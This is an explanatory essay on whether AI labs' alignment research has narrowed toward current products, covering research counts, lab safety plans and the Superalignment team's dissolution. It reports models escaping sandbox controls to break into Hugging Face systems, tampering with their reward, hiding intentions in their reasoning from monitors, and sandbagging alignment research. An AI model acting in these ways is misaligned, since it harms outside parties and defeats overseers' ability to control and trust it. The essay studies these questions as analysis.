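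Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright. Papers on these subjects made up 4% of the companies' published work on generative AI and 6% of the universities', so the share was low in both groups. The companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, about 16% compared with 12%.

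The keywords were also crude. To find research on medical uses, Strauss and colleagues searched for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance". A paper about people asking a chatbot to explain their symptoms could easily contain none of these terms.

The two studies reach such different conclusions mainly because they draw their categories differently:

| Research topic | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
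|---|---|---|
| Training an assistant on human preferences | Enhancing human feedback | Alignment |
| Whether AI systems tend to seek power | Power-seeking tendencies | Alignment |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety evaluations | Testing and evaluation |
| Proofs that a new kind of AI is safe | Safety by design | No category of its own |
| Racial bias in a model's answers | Mostly outside the study | Ethics and bias |
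| Addictive or manipulative chatbots | Outside the study | Post-deployment risks and model traits |

Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes both papers on making Claude more helpful and papers on whether a superintelligence would seize power. Growth in that category can't show whether companies are turning towards distant dangers or towards their next release. Delaney and colleagues separate these kinds of paper, and found 31 on human feedback and three on power-seeking. But they excluded most of the topics that worry Strauss and colleagues, so they couldn't have found that those topics were neglected.

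Both sides can use the same paper as an example. In June 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that a model trained in simple settings could later hack its own reward system. Delaney and colleagues cite the paper as research on power-seeking and note that it overlaps with work on model organisms. Strauss and colleagues list it under sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, and count it among the rare examples of a company paying attention to problems that arise when models are in use. Both descriptions are defensible because the experiment began with flattery and ended with the model tampering with its reward.

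The two complaints are compatible. Most pre-release research may concern a model that customers will be using next month, rather than the distant future. A lab that put nearly all its effort into training and testing that model would neglect both theory and what happens to people once they start using the model.

Silva and Oduro's figures fit this picture quite well. Of the 2,182 safety papers they counted, only 28 were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous abilities or biological risks, and only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. About 94% relied on automated measurements.

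These counts also depend on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. They used a narrow definition of safety, modelled on the companies' own safety policies, which put most research on social bias under ethics. They acknowledged that this partly determined the result in advance, and they also used measures that didn't depend on the definition, such as the vocabulary of the abstracts.

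### What a paper count misses

The most obvious gap in these counts is unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues point out that research which makes a model both safer and more capable is valuable to competitors, so a company may keep it to itself. Publishing a defence against attacks may help the attackers. Some researchers also don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

This gap may be growing. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues think the lab may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research towards its Gemini products probably also contributed to the drop.

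It is hard to know whether the count overstates or understates the labs' interest in long-range problems. If the labs hide their most commercially useful safety work and publish theory that no competitor can exploit, the count overstates it. But Delaney and colleagues excluded research that companies shared in some form other than a paper, so the count would miss the informal posts in which researchers often describe speculative ideas about future systems.

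*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) shows how badly such counts can go wrong. Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and a language model decided from the titles which ones were about safety. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI and, to Finke's surprise, fell steadily at Anthropic.

But a reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. Another reader objected that the labs publish little of their research on improving language models. If so, nobody can work out from public documents what share of the labs' effort goes to safety.

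Finke acknowledged all this and described the result as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to what matters. The safety share of a lab's research also doesn't measure the mix of topics within safety. For example, Anthropic could double its spending on safety and put all the new money into safety work on its next product.

Rules about authorship also affect the totals. Suppose a DeepMind researcher writes a paper with nine university researchers. Delaney and colleagues count it as a whole DeepMind paper if the DeepMind researcher is the first author or if DeepMind puts the paper on its website. Otherwise they don't count it. Strauss and colleagues would give DeepMind a tenth of a paper in either case. Their method is fairer to large collaborations, but it can't show who had the idea or led the work.

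Both methods also count a minor paper the same as a landmark one. Counting citations instead can give a very different result. After adjustment for authorship, OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI in Strauss and colleagues' data and Carnegie Mellon University had 878, but OpenAI's papers had slightly more citations in total (17,709 to 17,030).

Citation counts have problems too. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which alone had about 13,000 citations. It is probably the most influential production alignment paper any lab has published.

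Neither study has a baseline from before the labs grew, which is the biggest problem with using them to tell whether research has narrowed. Delaney and colleagues begin in 2022 and combine 31 months into one period, so they can't show a trend. Strauss and colleagues track the companies year by year from 2020, but they have no category for theory. Neither study covers 2017 and 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the original papers on human preferences and debate.

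Extending the 2024 count backwards would not show whether the labs had abandoned the long-range aims they had in 2018. Those early papers would be counted under "enhancing human feedback", and that category's share could stay the same even if the labs had dropped all of those aims. Someone would have to sort the papers by what each was meant to achieve, which titles and abstracts often don't reveal.

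## What do the labs' own research plans cover?

All three frontier labs have published research plans, in which they acknowledge the dangers of much more capable AI. A fairer criticism than saying they ignore those dangers is that they schedule work mainly on the models they already have, especially at Anthropic.

The comparison is rough because the documents differ in kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a 145-page research paper. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood on 19 October 2026, is a list of company goals with deadlines. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) is a statement of principles, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards the company uses from training to release.

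### The dangers they name

DeepMind's paper covers misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, which come from the way many people and systems interact. It goes deeper into misuse and misalignment, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers think human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that they count harms that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm.

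OpenAI's 2025 statement lists misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society as risks, with results that could be as bad as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The company wants alignment methods that improve as models become more capable, even once the models are more powerful than people.

Anthropic's roadmap is more specific about timing. The company thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI as soon as early 2027. It also judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its present models to be "very low (though not negligible)".

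The labs' research plans still name long-range dangers. But naming a danger takes little effort, so it is more informative to look at what the labs think they can prepare for.

### What they assume about future AI

DeepMind's paper is unusually helpful here because it states its assumptions, and each of them rules something out.

It assumes that AI will keep improving through the current approach, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and it leaves out preparation for AI built in a quite different way. Christiano made the same bet on prosaic AI in 2016.

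The researchers also assume that AI could surpass the human level. In a passage The Decoder quoted, they say they "do not see any fundamental blockers" to this. Their plan therefore can't rely on people always being able to check an AI system's work unaided, which counts against the claim that alignment research has narrowed toward the problems of current models.

The labs treat the arrival date of advanced AI as uncertain, so they want methods that a developer could use at short notice. Some other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, so the labs' plans can include theory but can't depend on it.

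They allow that progress may accelerate once AI does AI research. If it does, safety research that people do entirely by hand will probably fall behind.

Finally, they assume "approximate continuity", which means roughly that capabilities won't leap far ahead without warning. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an unofficial summary of the paper, says this lets developers test their methods as capabilities grow and find flawed assumptions along the way. The methods therefore have to work on foreseeable systems, not on arbitrarily capable ones.

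If AI capabilities improve continuously, experiments on each model are good practice for the slightly better one that follows. A sudden jump could leave developers facing a system far beyond anything they have tested, which is the case that worried Soares and Fallenstein in 2014. Even continuous progress could be fast enough to give testers very little time to learn from each step. If AI systems began doing ten times as much research per month, and capabilities rose in proportion, four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress at the old rate.

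OpenAI now makes the same assumption, having changed its mind. It used to picture the arrival of AGI as a single moment that people could only practise for. That view led it to initially hold back GPT-2, an early language model with modest abilities. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make each system safe is to learn from the one before. It says it moves forward step by step "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". Working backward is a fair description of what MIRI did.

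This belief gives OpenAI a non-commercial reason to study current models. It is also very convenient for a company that sells models, since it implies that releasing them "aids rather than opposes safety", but it could still be correct.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. Staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) treats this as evidence for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each. The approach worked in that people found the problem and could respond to it. But the old tests hadn't predicted what the new model would do, and the next unexpected failure may be worse.

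### Planning for alignment to fail

A worse surprise had come the same month, July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's November document describes the tighter rules that followed. The company combines four defences: alignment, sandboxes that limit what a model can reach, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also concluded from the break-in that isolation alone can't contain highly capable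 models. It has to rely more on alignment once staff use a model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's code.

The other labs are planning for the same possibility. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders and concedes that alignment may never be fully solved. In April 2025, Anthropic's alignment team argued that people can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment even if they can't solve alignment.

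It is hard to say whether this is narrowing. Most of the work is security engineering around present models, and a break-in prompted much of it at OpenAI. But a company that expects its own AI to attack it is taking misalignment more seriously than one that trusts its training. Still, these defences give no reason to expect that a much more capable system would be safe. OpenAI hopes to get closer to one, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star".

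### What has a deadline

Only Anthropic's plan has a real timetable. Its roadmap contains five dated goals:

- a policy proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies (December 2026)
- automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models (January 2027)
- centralised records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models (January 2027)
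- a policy framework for the pace of AI development (January 2027)
- a broad improvement in security (July 2027)

None of these is alignment research, though the monitoring goal would help with misaligned models.

Anthropic retired an alignment goal on 19 October 2026 and preserves the text in *Previous goals*. Under that goal, the company had promised to keep its public constitution for Claude up to date, check a sample of its post-training data against that constitution, and assess Claude's behaviour with help from interpretability. It had also promised to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by trying its assessments on deliberately misaligned models.

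Anthropic did much of this. It kept the constitution current and made the assessments routine, but tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running it regularly. The company says it is thinking about which goals would be most effective for alignment. It has promised to keep updating the constitution, but has set no new alignment goal with a deadline.

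This was production alignment almost by definition. Even its long-term aim was for released versions of Claude to rarely commit egregious violations "in ways that Claude itself could detect". The long-term worry, however, is about violations that neither people nor a trusted model would notice.

Anthropic's earlier essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) planned for worlds in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy, very hard or practically impossible. The roadmap has no equivalent. But the essay was about research strategy, whereas Anthropic chose the roadmap's goals largely because they need many departments to cooperate, and a public deadline helps with that. A few researchers working on an idea about debate don't need such a deadline. A timetable also favours work that people know how to finish over theoretical work, where nobody can sensibly promise a breakthrough by a set date.

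The roadmap therefore leaves out much of what Anthropic's researchers do. In November 2024 the alignment team sketched arguments that a developer might use to rule out misalignment risks in models capable of sabotage. In January 2025 it listed technical problems on which it wanted to see progress, including how to supervise systems whose work people can't reliably judge. Its later research includes a method for drawing out a model's skills without human-supplied answers (June 2025) and a way to test defences against scheming AI that deliberately does poor alignment research (June 2026). All of this work concerns problems that get worse as AI becomes more capable.

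Anthropic's forecast also makes its short timetable easier to defend. If AI might automate top research teams in early 2027, a goal for July 2027 may concern a system far more capable than today's. Anthropic also has little reason to start a ten-year programme if it believes the forecast.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers named** | Chemical and biological weapons, theft of models, sabotage by models, AI-driven research that moves too fast | Mainly misuse and misalignment; also accidents and structural risks | Misuse, misaligned AI, disruption of society |
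| **Most capable system considered** | AI that could replace large teams of top researchers | AI beyond the human level, as far as developers can foresee it | Superintelligence |
| **How AI will develop** | Very fast; no stated view on methods | Through today's methods, without sudden leaps | As a series of systems, each offering lessons for the next |
| **Place of theory** | None in the roadmap | Useful, but guarantees may come too late | Mostly outside the company, or later with AI's help |
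| **Deadlines** | December 2026 to July 2027, none for alignment research | None | None for alignment research |

### Research for much more capable systems

DeepMind's plan contains the clearest counterexamples to narrowing. One of its main ideas for supervising AI beyond human ability is debate, which the company's researchers had been studying for years. DeepMind also does some work close to agent foundations. In 2025 its researchers proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, a result that no product depends on.

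OpenAI mostly pays outside researchers to do theory. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund supports work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI argues that labs should do the research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that in many other kinds of inquiry they "do not retain a comparative advantage". It adds that outside work on foundations would matter most if today's dominant methods failed to scale.

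OpenAI's grant is sensible, and it is also what critics would predict. By making it, OpenAI concedes that some important research doesn't fit a lab's plans. Leaving that research to outsiders narrows OpenAI's own work, but the grant somewhat broadens the field as a whole. The grant makes up about a fifth of the fund, which totals more than £27 million, and is roughly what MIRI spent in one of its more expensive years. That is a small amount for a hedge against the failure of the company's whole approach.

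OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the fundamental problem is generalisation, meaning whether values that a model learned in training will still guide it in unfamiliar situations, including when it thinks nobody is watching. Pachocki sees weaknesses in two current methods. The first rewards a model for following written principles. It works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that went against the spirit of their training. The second method trains a model on material that encourages good values, but later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its good-sounding thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

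OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and Pachocki doubts that it can develop one soon without more powerful AI. So for now, he thinks being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. The company's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, much as Leike proposes at Anthropic. Under this plan, the theory would come only after the kind of AI whose safety it was meant to explain already exists.

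Pachocki's main bet on testing shows how hard it can be to separate product work from long-range research. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If developers reward only the result and never grade the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, and a monitor can look for them. OpenAI designed a product around this long-term safety method when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company hid the model's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it.

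Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on that method less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. This is a problem with current models, but people worried about long-term dangers had expected methods like this one to become less reliable.

### Where the staff and computing power go

A research plan is weak evidence of what a company spends its resources on, partly because plans change. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of an ambitious project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into more immediate improvements. Near-term work delayed longer-term work in this case, but the work was in security, not alignment, and Anthropic says it broadly met the new date. Anthropic states in its roadmap that the goals can change, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible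 Scaling Policy v3* that they are "public goals" and not commitments.

Anthropic also removes some material from the public version, partly to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time staff and board can read the rest. DeepMind's plan is a research paper, which doesn't oblige the company's leaders to fund any of the work.

Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's plans give the number of people working on theory, on long-range problems or on the next release. OpenAI might struggle to produce these numbers, since *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, describes alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams". Anthropic's research page lists 51 posts by its alignment team and 35 by its interpretability team, but post counts are a poor measure of staffing because a post can take one person a week or a large group a year.

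OpenAI's one relevant published figure for computing power comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). That is a substantial amount, but it isn't 20% of OpenAI's total computing power, and it goes to monitoring models, not to alignment research. In 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research, but the promise doesn't show how much the team received.

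## What happened to the lab teams set up for long-range work?

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best case for studying how long-range research fares inside a company that sells AI. OpenAI created the team to work on a problem its products did not yet pose, promised it a lot of computing power, and disbanded it after about ten months. Several people who knew the team's work have described what went wrong.

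### Four years to align a superintelligence

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, would lead the work. They expected RLHF to stop working once people could no longer judge what AI systems were doing.

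The team's plan, which Leike still favours, was to build an automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the research. To make sure it could trust this researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help people judge other systems' work, and to study how training carries over to tasks that nobody can judge. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

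OpenAI said all this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. So in 2023 the company itself distinguished production alignment from long-range research. But Leike and Sutskever called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and the team never did the kind of theoretical work MIRI had pursued.

### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the team's main published experiment. A superhuman model might write a million lines of code that no person could check. No such model existed to test, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

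First they trained the small model, the teacher, on a task with correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

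(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, would recover none of it. The researchers hoped for better because a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks, and the teacher's labels may only need to show it which task people want done.

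They used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | More than 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the teacher's labels |
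| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Training a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences |

The best result came from the most unequal pair of models on the language tasks, where the reward for confidence raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but no method worked in every setting.

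The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, which is the central step of RLHF and the task closest to OpenAI's business. The researchers used the company's own ChatGPT data for this task, and they concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. OpenAI would have had little reason to fund this experiment if it wanted only good news about its product, though Burns and colleagues also pointed out that a solution would make it more convenient to align existing models.

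They acknowledged that the real problem could be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily copy human mistakes. This is the Alignment Research Center's worry about a reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway. In the experiment, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often, even though they were learning from the teachers' labels. This is encouraging, but the students' earlier training had not specifically prepared them to imitate small language models, whereas training on human writing may prepare future models to imitate people. The students had also been trained on plenty of human writing about similar tasks. A superhuman model may have learned things that no person has ever written down, which may be harder to draw out.

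### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. One of the six said this prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

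According to one of the sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI still had time to keep its promise when it disbanded the team. That might excuse a small allocation in the first year, but it doesn't explain why managers kept refusing requests from a team that was so far below its eventual share.

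There are two explanations for the refusals. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. This alone would make the refusals mainly a result of the failed attempt to remove Altman. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which suggests that long-range research was already losing out to other uses of the chips. Even on the first explanation, a team is in a weak position if it needs a powerful patron to get what the company has publicly promised it.

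Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and found it increasingly hard to do crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

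Leike's departure is better evidence than most because his complaint was partly about culture but also about resources for a particular kind of research, and other people who knew the team's work supported his complaint. If the six sources are right, managers gave a long-range team too few resources, against its leaders' wishes, though this was only one team at one company.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn read this as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. If that reading is right, narrowing was close to company policy. The contrast between testing and theory is a little unfair to the Superalignment team, though,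 because its best-known result came from testing models.

### What outlived the team

OpenAI said it had merged the team into its wider research organisation. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, wrote that the best explanation was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. But several safety experts told The Information, a technology news site, that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create conflict between the two groups.

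Both views could be partly right. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model can influence it earlier, but they are easier to reassign when a launch is late. Once a team has no separate budget, outsiders can't tell whether the work has shrunk.

The leadership didn't last either. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report carried by Techyes. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by February 2025 Schulman had joined a company started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

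The team's ideas did much better than the team itself. Its central plan is now a priority for OpenAI as a whole, and Leike took the plan with him to Anthropic. Anthropic also works on two of the team's other ideas through its deliberately misaligned models and its weak-teacher experiment.

Theorists took up the weak-to-strong experiment too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the student can do. It proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns against training the student too long on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues had found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. This lab experiment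 gave theorists something new to work on, which is the reverse of what critics fear.

OpenAI no longer has a group with a public goal, a four-year timeline ending in July 2027, and a claim on a stated amount of computing power. OpenAI still works on the problem, but no team there has to report publicly on how close it came to the goal.

### Two teams with misleading names

Lists of the safety teams that OpenAI has closed usually include two others, and neither says much about technical alignment research.

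OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, worked on policy. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. Brundage expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish more freely.

Brundage's later criticism of OpenAI was also about policy. When the company explained in 2025 why it favours releasing models in stages, he accused it of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the new position subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection concerns the burden of proof before a launch, which a company could get wrong even if it funded plenty of theoretical research.

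The "alignment" in the Mission Alignment team's name referred to OpenAI's alignment with its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, not to whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its work to other groups. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) treats this closure and the end of Superalignment as part of a pattern of OpenAI removing the people responsible for safety. That may be a fair complaint about the company's priorities, but only one of OpenAI's three team closures counts as evidence of a decline in long-range alignment research.

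### The disputes of autumn 2026

A new round of departures began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent a total of three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage that produces a raw language model, rather than on safety. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry.

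Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. These objections are about pace and who gets to decide, so a lab would not resolve them by moving even half its safety staff to theory.

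The best-known reply from Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work and was giving his own opinion. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. His reply matters more to the question of narrowing than the resignation does, because he has stayed and helps direct the research. But it shows only that the long-range problem is unsolved, and he did not say that work on current models was the reason.

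At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain them in detail.

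It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what information was involved. The dispute is mainly about candour. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let outside monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

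Their dismissal could still affect what people study, though so far this is only a plausible fear. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, which will matter more as models become more capable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. If researchers conclude that this kind of cooperation can get them fired, some will choose projects they can do without talking to outsiders. The employer would then have narrowed the research, even if no manager cancelled a project.

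David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company around the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he described its culture as broken. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), his main complaint is that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant.

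Robinson also criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing models in stages. He wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This criticism comes closest to a complaint about research, because OpenAI relies on the same reasoning when it concentrates on its current models. Learning from failures works only as long as people can survive them. But Robinson's remedy was more care before each launch, which a company could take without doing more work on long-range problems. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

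Also in October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice is about whom to work for, and following it would not necessarily move research away from current models. Bengio had already founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives", and *Introducing LawZero* gives deception, cheating and self-preservation in today's frontier models as the reason for starting it.

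In the reported accounts, nobody in this group says a manager took them off long-range research. Leike's complaint in 2024 was much closer to that. The later departures are evidence of serious distrust inside the labs, but people who already believe research has narrowed can easily read more into them.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

On paper, Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, from studying long-range threats to production alignment. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was once MIRI's largest donor, where he wrote long reports on why advanced AI might seek power and whether it might scheme against its developers. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave.

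In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, and that the document would matter more as Claude became superhuman in more ways. He had been writing about frontier AI from a distance and wanted to see what putting his ideas into practice would involve. He saw the move as a way to continue working on the long-range problem.

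Carlsmith also gave a good argument against the job. Most of the risk of an AI catastrophe may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. "Do not take over the world" should be easy to write, but it is hard to build a system that complies. He gave this argument some weight, but thought that even an obedient system could do terrible things if its instructions were subtly wrong, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may not be clear.

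Carlsmith also put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He believed that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the existing plans amounted to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. He still thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic in it, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

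Two of Carlsmith's other worries are relevant to whether the labs narrow the field. He agreed that Anthropic may employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and leave other organisations short of talent, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem. He also worried that the job would change what he believed or was willing to say. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs the company's approval to publish about his work there but can write freely about other AI topics, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He admitted that colleagues, shares in the company and a busy schedule could influence him even without a rule restricting what he says.

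One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job. Another thought Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently, which seems fairer. Either way, he had long-range worries and decided that working on Claude was the best way to act on them, which shows how a field can move towards current models without anyone being diverted.

### How far leavers and joiners speak for the rest

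The safety researchers who make the news by leaving are a tiny and unusual sample. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a small workforce for such a large task, but it still means that dozens stay for each one who makes the news by leaving.

Researchers who leave a lab are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them think it is pushing them towards product work. Half of those 20 quit, along with 4 of the other 80, who leave for unrelated reasons. The complaint is then shared by 10 of the 14 who left (71%) and 10 of the 86 who stayed (about 12%). The true figure was 20%, so asking only the leavers would greatly exaggerate the problem, and asking only those who stayed would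 understate it. Reporters add to the exaggeration because they tend not to cover amicable resignations.

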